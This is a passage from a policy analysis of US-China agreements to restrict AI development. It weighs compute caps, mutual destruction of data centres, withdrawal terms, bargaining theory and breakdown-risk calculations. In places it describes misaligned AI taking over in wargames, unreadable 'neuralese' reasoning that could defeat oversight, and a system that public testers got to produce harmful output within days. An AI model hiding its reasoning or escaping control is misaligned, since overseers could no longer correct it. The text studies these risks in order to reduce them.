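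Kokotajlo accepts that someone might still call the bluff. He imagines a new American president who is enthusiastic about AI, at a time when researchers have made real progress on alignment. American companies say they now have a safe path to superintelligence. Other governments are not convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and don't want to wreck their economies over something that may never happen. The United States goes ahead, and everyone else hopes for the best. Kokotajlo considers even this much better than the current race, because people would have had years to study the danger and other governments would have judged the risk acceptable.

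That reply fits an open dispute about safety better than a sudden crisis over Taiwan, in which the two sides would stop sharing research and have only days to decide. A government might also hold back because the consequences of retaliation would be too severe, even if it thinks the risk is very high.

A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let p be the chance of disaster if the victim does nothing, q the chance if it destroys the cheater's compute, L the harm from a disaster and C the cost of losing its own compute in return. Carrying out the threat is worthwhile only if

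(p − q) × L > C

Suppose, with invented numbers, that L is 100 and q is 20%. In the first years of the agreement, when the economy depends only a little on AI, C might be 10, so the government should act if p is above 30%. If C has grown to 50 by the late 2030s, the government should act only if p is above 70%. The threat therefore becomes less believable as the economy comes to depend on AI, which is also when the overhang is largest and a working fail-safe matters most.

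Davidson's possible fix is to have highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres whenever they detect a breach, without waiting for a leader's approval. This would remove the risk that a leader hesitates, but a false alarm could then ruin both economies. The arrangement would also contradict Trump and Xi's understanding about keeping humans in military decisions.

### Capping compute and letting software advance

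Davidson leans towards the alternative of building fewer chips in the first place. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories, and let AI improve slowly through better methods. If the agreement broke down, the parties could start building again, but that would take time. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke, and its owners could buy the chips from existing factories. In Gan's model, growing compute shortens the response window during a pause, so a cap would help there too.

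The main drawback is that developers would find it harder to use safe but inefficient methods, such as models that reason in readable text. Future models may instead reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read, because it is more efficient. If readable reasoning needs ten times as much compute, a country with plenty of chips can still use it, but a country under a cap would get only a tenth as much work from its AI as it would with neuralese.

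Kokotajlo also thinks new methods are usually more dangerous than larger versions of familiar models, because they may break the techniques researchers use to keep AI under control. Davidson accepts this, but he thinks researchers will eventually have to learn to align neuralese systems, because otherwise the world will have to enforce a ban on them indefinitely.

Software is also harder to keep from covert projects. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* uses the guesses that 67% of progress in methods would leak to them under full publication and that 10% of progress from larger training runs would. On these guesses, covert projects would get about 38% of all progress if half came from each source, and 67% if all of it came from better methods.

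Davidson suggests that companies could reduce the leak by improving their security and favouring methods that work only on very large numbers of chips. They could also design software and chips together, so that stolen software would run badly on a covert project's hardware. None of these measures would be perfect, and some would mean giving up the openness that makes Plan A's research easier to monitor.

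A cap on chips can still end badly. The AI Futures Project has run about ten games that began with both governments interested in something like Plan A. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in roughly two of them, players restricted compute without monitoring how developers used it. They kept tightening the limits, and after a couple of years researchers had learned little about alignment because few people could work with the AI systems. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AI took over.

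Davidson's proposal would allow much more research than that, so the games are only weak evidence against it. They do suggest that having fewer chips after a collapse helps little if researchers have learned nothing in the meantime. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* makes a similar point with guesses about the chance of a great future: 95% after ten years of a well-run Plan A, 50% after ten years of harsh compute caps with no exception for safety research, and 20% with no slowdown. But the first two figures compare an excellent version of Plan A with a crude version of compute caps.

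Davidson's best reason to start with few chips is that governments could change their minds later. They do not yet know whether mutual compute destruction would work, whether inspectors could find every covert project, or how hard it will be to align neuralese systems. If they discover that they need more chips, they can build them, although that would take a while. It would be harder to start with many and cut back, because governments would have to persuade the owners of hugely valuable data centres and factories to scrap them if the threat of destruction turned out not to be credible.

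Kokotajlo makes a similar argument on the other side, that nobody can uninvent an algorithm. Governments can destroy a data centre, but a method remains available to everyone who has learned it. Capping compute while letting software advance therefore keeps one option open but gives up another. The case for starting with few chips is good, but it does not show that software should advance quickly in the meantime. Capping compute and also slowing software would keep both options open, but progress would be slower and the benefits fewer.

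Davidson and Kokotajlo hold fairly similar views. Davidson says he is unsure which approach is safer, and Kokotajlo says he would be very happy with a version of Plan A that banned new data centres and allowed more progress in algorithms.

### Removing chips and chip factories

A cap would leave existing data centres in place, but if governments scrapped most AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that left the agreement would have very little hardware to race with. Scher and colleagues estimate that rebuilding might take a decade or more, which suggests that the other parties would have years to respond or negotiate a new agreement.

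This would also close a gap in Plan S, which bans AI research but lets chip factories keep expanding slowly. If the ban collapsed after 20 years, developers might have far more and better chips than when it began. The renewed race could be faster than the one the ban had prevented.

A thorough ban on advanced chip factories would cause very large losses. These factories also make chips for phones, ordinary computers and scientific instruments, so the ban might push computing back to roughly where it was in 2005. Governments would have to compensate some of the world's most valuable companies, and people would lose access to AI systems that are already fairly safe.

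Removing chips would also make any hidden ones more important. According to *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, a covert project under Plan A would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the agreement, and about a 10% chance of secretly reaching the level of the top human experts before 2040. Even if it succeeded, the rest of the world would already have AI at that level.

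If everyone else had scrapped their chips, the covert project would be far ahead of every other country once it matched what the leading companies could do when the agreement began. To do that, it would need methods 30 times as efficient. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, that would take about three years. A small team cut off from other researchers would be much slower, but even at 1.4 times a year (an invented rate), it would need only about ten years. Its rivals would then need years to rebuild their factories.

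Kokotajlo objects that any complete halt would leave governments with no open projects to speed up if they suspected a covert one. Under Plan A, they could let the open projects go a little faster to stay ahead of the covert project, although they would have to be careful because it would copy some of the open projects' work.

He also points out that people who fear covert projects should fear an unrestricted race even more. If a small hidden group could reach superintelligence in two years, companies with far more chips could probably get there within months. The threat of covert projects may therefore be a good reason to prefer Plan A to a complete halt, but it is a poor reason to prefer no agreement. Dismantling the chip industry protects well against open withdrawal, which governments would see coming, but less well against a stockpile inspectors never found.

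### Deciding when limits should end

Most proposals give much more detail on how to impose limits than on when to lift them. In a July 2026 paper on when to lift them, Finke assumes that NATO's members and China have signed an agreement that caps the compute developers may use to train a model, but that some countries with weaker AI programmes have not.

Finke distinguishes relaxation conditions, which allow the cap to rise once the parties have met them, from termination conditions, which end the whole agreement. Finke treats termination as an extreme form of relaxation, because a high enough cap is the same as no cap. Members that can see how to reach looser limits within the agreement have less reason to leave it.

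Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that defines when it has served its purpose. They mostly deal with states that want to leave early, probably because their drafters did not expect the danger to go away. Research will not make a nuclear warhead safe, so there is no obvious moment to lift a limit on warheads. An AI agreement holds back something that its members want and that researchers may learn to make safe, so the members need some way to tell when the researchers have succeeded.

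Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, listed here in order of importance:

- Accuracy: the condition reflects the real danger, even if companies try to manipulate it.
- Sovereignty: governments keep enough control over their own decisions.
- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the parties have met the condition.
- Precedent: similar terms have worked in earlier agreements.

The order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. The table gives Finke's ratings.

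| What would loosen or end the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing set in advance | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A member withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
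| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The last condition is the only one that Finke rates as highly accurate, but it is hard to write down. Finke describes a system whose developers paid people to attack it. After 3,000 hours of testing in total, no tester had made it produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. The system would have passed if an agreement had required it to withstand 3,000 hours of such testing.

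Simpler conditions are easier to abuse. If the limits expire on a fixed date, companies can stockpile chips and lobby against renewal as the date approaches. If the limits end only if there are no accidents, someone who wants to keep them can cause an accident.

Nobody yet knows the right condition for relaxing the limits, so Finke would postpone choosing it. The limits would apply for a first term of five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the members would have to approve them. If the members could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement for another two years or let it end.

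Finke's proposal borrows from the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments agreed to study the ozone layer before they accepted any binding limits. Finke puts the limits first because AI moves much faster than ozone loss. The members then decide how to lift the limits after seeing how they affect safety research. The members have the final say because some would find an outside body's conditions too strict and others would find them too loose.

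A fixed first term makes the agreement easier to sign, but it also lets everyone know in advance when the agreement might collapse. A government that wanted to race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the limits to lapse. Under the MIRI draft, which has no end date, the limits would remain in force during such a deadlock. Finke's version would be safer if the parties also restricted chip production, so that a large overhang did not build up during the five years.

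### How much notice to give

Finke would also let a member leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The main example is a country outside the agreement that suddenly gets enough chips to compete and starts to build a data centre for them. Members would need to be free of the limits before the data centre was finished. The fastest plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but builders have finished one leading AI facility in about four, so Finke chose four. This is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in a study of 86 international agreements.

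If members could reliably prevent or predict such a build-up, this reason for a short notice period would no longer apply. If no outsider could realistically catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

Four months' notice is probably also long enough to protect the other members. Gan's calculations allow one or two months for a paused leader to restart its research, so the leader could be ready by the time the notice expired. But the notice protects them only if the departing country keeps to the limits and admits inspectors until its last day in the agreement. Finke assumes the main penalty for breaking the agreement would be a loss of reputation, which might not restrain a government that thinks it can win.

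The MIRI draft has much tougher exit terms, which require 12 months' notice and the loss of large clusters. A state in a hurry to leave would have a strong reason to ignore them, and the other members might then get no warning. Strict exit terms therefore need enforcement, or governments will leave by breaking them.

Drafters also have to say who decides whether an event is extraordinary. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still do not accept that its withdrawal was valid. Another useful rule, from the 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons, keeps a member at war bound until the conflict ends. A similar rule in an AI agreement might stop a government from leaving during a crisis over Taiwan, although the government would also be most tempted to ignore the rule then.

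### Limits that change in stages

Negotiators can agree to limits that loosen over time. Finke expects a series of small increases in the compute cap, and Plan A's ceiling on capability would also rise. If such an agreement failed early, the parties would have built up less compute and capability than if they had started with its most permissive terms. A government that disliked the current limits could also wait for the next review instead of leaving.

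Reviews can end in deadlock, so an agreement should specify what happens to its limits if they do. Suppose an agreement forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result threefold each year. After two years, the same limit allows models that would once have needed nine times as much compute. To keep capability where it was, members would have to lower the limit to about 10²³ FLOP. A deadlock therefore makes the agreement more permissive if the limit stays in force until everyone agrees to change it, but leaves capability roughly where it was if the limit automatically falls threefold each year.

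Plan A has no rule for settling disagreements of this kind. In one episode from its story, a Chinese company in 2031 finds a promising way for AI systems to keep learning after release. Safety tests would become less useful, because a system could gain new abilities after passing them. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators think it is fine. The American president calls Xi, and they threaten and shout at each other. Xi agrees to a ban if the United States accepts one too.

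A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan asks whether this means a "regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". International agreements normally give their members a way to settle disputes without a test of strength, as the World Trade Organization's procedures are supposed to do. The critic expects governments to want such procedures before they sign an agreement under which a failed negotiation could end with the destruction of both countries' data centres.

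Kokotajlo replied that the authors had debated how much structure to include and would gladly adopt a better system if someone proposed one. He thinks open research and mutual compute destruction would be a big improvement on the present situation even without such a system. The critic suspects that such a system would be hard to agree on, because the United States and China would each reject any procedure that favoured the other, and neither would want to give a third country the deciding vote.

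The MIRI draft's emergency limits, which lapse unless the council approves them, offer a partial solution. Plan A could include something similar by letting either government suspend a new method for 90 days while experts from both countries tested it. An unjustified objection would then cause a three-month delay instead of a confrontation, though the suspension would not settle who was right. Negotiators could give each government a fixed number of suspensions a year to stop one side from objecting to everything.

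## Choosing how permissive an agreement to accept

Notice periods, staged limits and emergency suspensions can make a breakdown less harmful, but a government still has to decide whether to sign the text in front of it. Most of that decision depends on four estimates:

- r is the risk of catastrophe in a race with no agreement.
- h is the risk if the agreement holds.
- b is the risk after the agreement breaks down.
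- q is the chance that it breaks down before its purpose is met.

Catastrophe here means something like human extinction, permanent loss of control over AI or a nuclear war. The agreement holds with probability 1 − q, so the total risk after signing is

(1 − q)h + qb

Signing is safer than racing when this is below r. If a breakdown would be worse than never having signed, so that b is higher than r, the condition becomes

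q < (r − h)/(b − h)

Suppose the risk after an agreement collapses (b) is no higher than the risk without one (r). An agreement that would reduce the risk while it held is then worth having at any probability of collapse (q) below 1, even 95%.

### How much risk of breakdown is acceptable

The table applies the rule to two illustrative sets of numbers, one for someone who thinks a race would probably end in disaster and one for someone who thinks it probably wouldn't.

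| | Pessimist about a race | Optimist about a race |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no agreement (r) | 75% | 10% |
| Risk if the agreement holds (h) | 10% | 3% |
| Risk after a breakdown (b) | 90% | 40% |
| Highest acceptable chance of breakdown (q) | 81% | 19% |
| Total risk if q is 50% | 50% | 21.5% |

The pessimist's limit is (0.75 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 81%, and the optimist's is (0.10 − 0.03)/(0.40 − 0.03), or 19%. The record of earlier agreements suggested that the chance of breakdown over ten years is very roughly 26 to 63%. Anywhere in that range, the pessimist should sign and the optimist should refuse.

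The pessimist's numbers are close to published ones. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under the plan with the most political will behind it, and at 75% with almost no dedicated effort to prevent one.

Nobody knows r, the risk from a race, to within ten percentage points, but a government may be able to decide without that precision. If it accepts the pessimist's h and b and thinks the agreement is as likely to break down as to hold, signing leaves a total risk of 50%. Signing would then be wrong only if r were below 50%, and the government can ask its advisers whether they are confident that it is.

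The optimist might still accept a short agreement, since a yearly breakdown risk of 2% would take about ten years to reach the 19% limit, and a yearly risk of 5% would take about four. The optimist could also ask for terms that leave the parties less to race with after a breakdown. If those terms lowered b from 40% to 15%, the highest acceptable chance of breakdown would rise from 19% to 58%.

### Strict or permissive

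The same arithmetic can compare two agreements. Suppose a strict agreement has a 50% chance of breaking down, with a 10% risk if it holds and a 75% risk if it breaks down. Suppose a permissive agreement has only a 35% chance of breaking down, but a 20% risk if it holds, because it allows more dangerous systems. The risk if the permissive agreement breaks down depends on the overhang.

| | Strict | Permissive, harmless overhang | Permissive, dangerous overhang |
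|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of breakdown (q) | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| Risk if it holds (h) | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Risk after a breakdown (b) | 75% | 75% | 90% |
| Total risk | 42.5% | 39.3% | 44.5% |

The permissive text is better only if its b is below 84%. This gives a rough test for a fail-safe such as mutual compute destruction. Suppose b is 75% if the fail-safe works and 90% if it doesn't. The permissive text is then safer as long as the fail-safe has at least a 38% chance of working.

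The best and worst columns differ by only about five percentage points, while each is at least 30 points better than a race with a 75% risk. If the numbers are even roughly right, whether the two governments sign one of these agreements matters much more than which one they sign.

Suppose the strict text has a 30% chance of getting both signatures and the permissive one has 60%, and that the countries race if the talks fail. Even if the permissive text has the dangerous overhang, proposing it is better:

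- Strict: 0.3 × 0.425 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.653
- Permissive: 0.6 × 0.445 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.567

In fact, the permissive text would need only a 32% chance of being signed to match the strict one.

This assumes that a government gets one attempt. If it could ask for the strict text first and fall back on the permissive one, it should do so as long as a refusal left at least a 40% chance of agreeing on the permissive text. This threshold ignores the time lost to failed talks, and a few months could matter a lot if AI was improving quickly.

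A permissive agreement can also lead to a strict one. Nate Soares of MIRI wants a complete shutdown and doubts that Plan A would work as written. But *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* quotes him as saying that trying it "doesn't look completely fatal", because the attempt might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down AI development.

### Why a lasting agreement is harder to reach

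The chance that states sign an agreement also depends on how long it will last, and a longer term can lower that chance. Many scholars had argued that states cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because a cheater then has more to lose. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, accepted this but pointed out that states first have to agree on terms, and that they have more reason to bargain hard when the terms will last longer.

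In Fearon's model, two states both want an agreement but prefer different texts. Each holds out for its favourite until one gives in, and both do without the benefits of cooperation while they wait. If the states don't settle at once, the average delay is

D / [i × (1 + c₁ + c₂ − D)]

D is how much more the better text is worth each year than the worse one, and c₁ and c₂ are what the two states lose each year without an agreement. The benefits of the agreement add up to 1 a year. The discount rate, i, is how much less the states value a benefit for each year they wait. It is higher if they expect the agreement to collapse soon.

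Fearon gives an example in which D is 1, each state loses 5 a year without an agreement, and i is 10%. The average delay is then one year, and the states have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. If they expected the agreement to last much longer and i fell to 2%, the average delay would be five years, and the chance of agreeing within a year would be 18%. These are the slowest outcomes the model allows, and states may well settle sooner.

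Uncertainty makes the waiting worse, because each side can hold out to prove that it doesn't need an agreement badly. In another version of the model, each state loses between 1 and 2 a year without an agreement, and knows its own loss but not its rival's. With i at 10%, a state that loses 2 a year gives in immediately, one that loses 1.5 waits four years, and one that loses 1.1 waits 17 years.

An agreement that fixed the balance between the United States and China for decades would therefore be hard to negotiate, whether it was strict or permissive. A strict agreement with a five-year term might be easier to sign than a permissive one with no end date.

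There are two reasons to think AI talks could go faster than this. First, Fearon's model allows the states only two possible texts, while real negotiators can compromise between them. This may help, though bargaining theory doesn't guarantee it. Second, the model assumes the states have unlimited time. If both leaders thought the race might end in superintelligence within a few years, they would have more reason to settle, because neither could count on better terms later. Leaders who don't believe this will keep bargaining as if they had decades.

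Fearon's model also shows that an agreement giving one state most of the benefits can be less likely to last, even if it looks like a diplomatic victory, because the other state has less to lose by cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agreement is worth 1 a year in total, a cheater gains 10 a year until its rival notices and responds, and each side loses 1 a year in a race. If the two states share the benefits equally, and i is 10%, neither will cheat as long as its rival would respond within about 18 months. If one state gets 90% of the benefits, it has to respond within about 13 months to deter the other from cheating.

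When leaders think nobody could enforce an agreement, Fearon expects them to discuss how to make enforcement possible, sign something vague, or not bargain at all. The AI dialogue between the United States and China has so far looked mostly like the second of these. The nuclear test ban is a more hopeful example. American and Soviet negotiators spent six years on a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. In 1963 they left out underground tests and banned the kinds that each side could detect from its own territory. President Kennedy seems to have seen this as only part of what he wanted, but both governments could enforce it.

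### Many countries or deep limits

Negotiators may also have to choose between strict limits and a large membership. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett predicted that environmental agreements would be either "broad but shallow", with many members that promise very little, or "narrow but deep", with a few that promise a lot, according to VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions*. The climate treaties fit this prediction fairly well. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound only 37 countries to substantial cuts in emissions. The Paris Agreement of 2015 has 195 signatories, but each chooses its own target. Barrett (2015) asked in *Global Consensus on Climate Change Is a Good Start* whether so many countries had agreed because the text required so little of them.

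A shallow agreement can still do more good than a deep one if it attracts enough extra members. In a simple model in Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024), every member gains from the others' cuts and pays for its own, and the cost rises with the square of the cut. Suppose ten eager countries would each cut emissions by 6 units. Each gains 9 × 6 from the other nine and pays 6²/2, for a net gain of 36. If they halved their cuts to 3 units and this persuaded five reluctant countries to make the same cuts, each member would get 14 × 3 − 3²/2, or 37.5. With only four new members, each would get 34.5, which is less than the original ten would have gained from the deeper agreement.

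In another of Harstad's models, a less demanding agreement can keep more members without each of them cutting less. Let w, from 0 to 1, be the weight given to other members' interests in setting each member's cut, so that a lower w means a less demanding agreement. Some members prefer to leave if there are more than 1 + 2/w of them, and each member's cut is proportional to w × (members − 1). If w is 1, the agreement can keep three members, and each cuts 2 units. If w is 0.1, it can keep 21, and each still cuts 0.1 × 20 = 2 units.

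Weakening an agreement to attract more countries works only if many countries matter and few would have joined anyway. For AI, very few matter at the moment. The United States and China together have about 90% of the world's AI compute, so a strict agreement between them would cover nearly all of it, and weakening the agreement to attract others would gain little. But more countries could matter later. In the Plan A scenario, an agreement between only these two would leave out almost half of the world's compute by 2040.

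AI also differs from the climate because a single country outside the agreement could endanger everyone by building misaligned superintelligence, whereas emissions cuts still help when one country ignores a climate treaty. An AI agreement therefore has to include every country able to build superintelligence, or prevent those outside it from getting the chips they would need, as the MIRI draft tries to do.

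Barrett (2018) makes a related argument for treaties that everyone joins. He finds that countries often do better if they choose the terms that are best for the group, among those that every country would accept. For AI, this would mean looking for the best limits that both the United States and China will accept. Limits that only American allies would sign might be much stricter on paper, but they would leave China free to race.

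Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, criticises the Kyoto negotiators for concentrating on targets and timetables and neglecting how to enforce the treaty and keep countries in it. AI negotiators could make the same mistake by spending months on whether to cap training at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP before settling who may inspect the data centres.

### The argument from limited duration

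The main argument for allowing steady progress is that no agreement will last forever, so the parties should use the time well. Astral Codex Ten argues that this time will be short, partly because of the record of arms control and the growing ease of hiding dangerous training. A project using chips that inspectors missed might also reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than ten years.

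The blog adds a reason that Plan A's main text leaves out. While the world waits for safe AI, it still faces nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers that AI might help prevent. As researchers spend longer on alignment, the risk from AI falls but these other risks add up, until going ahead is safer than waiting. The two countries should therefore move "as fast as possible without compromising on safety".

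Suppose that a race carries a 75% risk, whether it happens before an agreement or after one collapses. Suppose also that if an agreement ends as planned, each year it lasted cuts the remaining risk from the AI that developers then build by a quarter. The table gives the total risk for agreements of different lengths.

| Planned length | Total risk if 7% a year break down | Total risk if 2% a year break down |
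|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 40% | 34% |
| 5 years | 35% | 23% |
| 10 years | 40% | 17% |
| 20 years | 57% | 25% |

The best length for an agreement is about six years if the risk of breakdown is 7% a year, and about ten years if it is 2%. Beyond that length, the benefit of extra safety research is smaller than the expected harm from the extra chance of a collapse.

However, this assumes that a breakdown makes all the safety research useless. If the research protected people equally well in a renewed race, and there was no overhang, a longer agreement would never be worse than a shorter one. The argument from limited duration is therefore strongest when chips are piling up, as they would under Plan A, or when the research would not apply to the systems a race produced.

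The argument also treats the yearly risk as fixed, although the parties might be able to lower it. It supports finishing the safety research quickly, which does not always require making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project wants more capable systems because it expects them to do most of that research. Someone who thought human researchers could do it would see less reason to allow more capable systems.

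Harstad shows that a short climate agreement can be worse than none. A country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit in the next round of talks. Countries expect this and invest less beforehand. With AI, governments might instead buy too many chips. If each country's reserve depends on what it owns when it signs, as under Plan A, each country has a reason to build up its stock before the talks end. Renegotiating the agreement every few years could give them that reason before each round.

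### Why others want less compute, a halt or almost nothing

Davidson, of Forethought, also accepts that an agreement may collapse, but he concludes that governments should begin by allowing less compute. He wants to lower b, even if the AI systems developers build under the agreement are somewhat harder to align, which would raise h. With the permissive text above, where q is 35%, cutting b from 90% to 75% would offset an increase in h from 20% to about 28%. The more likely a breakdown is, the larger the increase in h that the same cut in b would offset.

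MIRI's researchers want a halt. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI, but they think racing is worse. A very high r is a reason to prefer almost any agreement to none, so it does not by itself justify a halt. MIRI's case against Plan A depends more on h. Soares expects people who work with AI systems on alignment to arrive at wrong answers and go ahead anyway, so a permissive agreement could end in disaster without breaking down.

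If h under the permissive text were 60% instead of 20%, that text's total risk would be 70.5%, barely better than a race. The strict text would be much safer, with a total risk of 42.5%. If the permissive text's h were above about 42%, the strict text would be the better one to propose even if it were half as likely to be signed. People who disagree about a halt could therefore make more progress by discussing how safely developers can use expert-level AI than how bad a race would be.

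Supporters of Plan A object that a halt has no good way to end. Supporters of a halt reply that the governing council could raise the limits once developers had made a convincing case for safety, and that future officials, who will know more than we do now, should judge when they have. This reply seems fair, though a council that needs unanimity might find it hard to agree on anything.

A country that expects to win an arms race may prefer to agree to very little. In 1955, US Secretary of State John Foster Dulles wrote in a memo that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely. He thought this gave the United States its greatest bargaining power, which "should not be cheaply relinquished". He preferred to continue an expensive arms race and wait for the Soviets to give way. Trump's refusal to slow AI development follows similar reasoning.

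Suppose the US government values controlling superintelligence alone at 1, sharing it with China at 0.6, Chinese control at 0.2 and a catastrophe at 0. (All the numbers here are invented.) It thinks a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, and that it has an 80% chance of winning if there is no catastrophe. It then values each outcome as follows:

- A race with no agreement: 0.6 × (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.504.
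- An agreement that holds, with a 10% risk: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.
- An agreement that breaks down, with a 50% risk and only a 55% chance of winning: 0.5 × (0.55 + 0.45 × 0.2) = 0.32.

The United States should sign only if the chance of a breakdown is below 16%. If it cared only about avoiding a catastrophe, the limit would be 75%. China, with the same values, should sign however likely a breakdown is, because it gets 0.216 from a race and 0.28 even from an agreement that breaks down.

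Tingley, a political scientist at Harvard, finds that a state that could lose bargaining power later is more likely to choose conflict the more it cares about the future. A far-sighted American government might therefore be more reluctant to sign than a short-sighted one. But the leader's objection gets weaker as the race gets more dangerous, because being ahead is worth little if the winner probably dies too. If the same government accepted the pessimist's figures of 75%, 10% and 90%, it should sign at any q below 69%, which is not far below the 81% threshold that applies when only catastrophe matters.

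Better terms can also raise the limit. In the example, it would rise from 16% to 30% if a working fail-safe restored the American chance of winning to 80% after a breakdown. But China might then refuse to sign, because it would still be behind.

### Common errors

People often compare an agreement with something other than the race that would replace it. Ramez Naam, a critic of Plan A, calls its controls on compute a recipe for authoritarianism. *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* replies that he is comparing it with a world where AI develops at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong. Supporters can make the opposite mistake by comparing a real race with an agreement that works perfectly. With the pessimist's numbers and an even chance of breakdown, they would claim that the agreement reduces the risk from 75% to 10%, when it only reduces it to 50% once the possible breakdown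 is included. People who argue for or against an agreement without giving even a rough number for the race or for the breakdown have probably made one of these mistakes.

A less obvious version of this error is to blame the agreement for danger that comes from the crisis in which it collapsed. Agreements tend to break down in a crisis, when a race would have been especially dangerous anyway. Suppose a race carries a 60% risk in calm times and a 90% risk in a crisis, and the two are equally likely, so r is 75%. If the agreement collapses only in a crisis, b is 90%, which is higher than r even though the agreement has made nothing worse. A government should therefore compare b with the risk a race would have carried in the same crisis without the agreement.

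Another mistake is to use the same q regardless of an agreement's terms. Suppose an official uses the permissive text's 35% chance of breakdown for both texts compared earlier. The strict text then appears to have a total risk of 33%, well below the permissive text's 39% or 44.5%. With the strict text's real q of 50%, its total risk is 42.5%, and the permissive text is better if its overhang is harmless. Someone is making this error if they claim that one agreement is safer than another because its limits are lower, without mentioning who would want to leave.

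Looser limits don't necessarily last longer, because they can create companies with a strong interest in ending the remaining limits. Forethought points out that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export controls on its chips, and expects far more resistance if a government tried to destroy most of the economy to enforce Plan A.

An agreement also delays AI's benefits, which is easy to overlook. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If AI could have prevented half of those deaths, nearly 4% of people would die during a ten-year delay who could have been saved. Adding 4 percentage points to h to roughly account for these deaths lowers the highest acceptable q from 81% to 80% for the pessimist about a race, and from 19% to 9% for the optimist. Plan A would sacrifice fewer benefits than a halt because it lets people use very capable AI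 throughout. If an argument for an agreement would be equally convincing for a delay of two years or fifty, it probably leaves out these lost benefits.

The downside is hardest to judge for people who do not know whether superintelligence is close. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, would oppose a slowdown if he was sure that AI would remain a normal technology, and would be much closer to Plan A if he expected superintelligence by 2030. He is unsure which is right. He suggests that people on both sides agree now on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, and become much more open to a slowdown if enough of them appear. A permissive agreement could include limits that tighten when enough of these signs appear. The objection is that governments have ignored red lines before, and that some of the signs might appear too late to be useful.

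Finally, a government that is too afraid of a collapse can lose most of an agreement's benefit through concessions. Suppose it has the permissive agreement with an h of 20% and thinks a breakdown would raise the risk to 90%. Its partner threatens to leave unless the limits are relaxed, which would raise h to 30%. If the government compares 30% only with 90%, it will give in, and the same reasoning would justify later concessions that raise h to 40% and then 50%. The warning sign is that officials defend each change by citing how bad a collapse would be and never compare the new terms with the original ones.

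Something similar happened in the Kennedy Round, trade talks that ended in 1967. According to a history that Fearon quotes, other countries thought the United States needed the talks to succeed, which encouraged them to wait for more American concessions. Their hopes faded when the administration did not ask Congress to extend its authority to negotiate, because this showed that the deadline was real. Later, in the Uruguay Round, negotiators let such deadlines pass three times.

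A government can protect itself by working out what the other side would lose from a collapse. If China also faced a 90% risk after a breakdown, its threat to leave over a minor limit would be hard to believe unless its leaders thought the risk was much lower. A fallback also helps, such as a reserve of chips or a narrower agreement that could survive on its own. Fear of failure is dangerous when only one side feels it, but it can also be useful, since Fearon thinks it pushes governments to settle disputes they might otherwise leave open.
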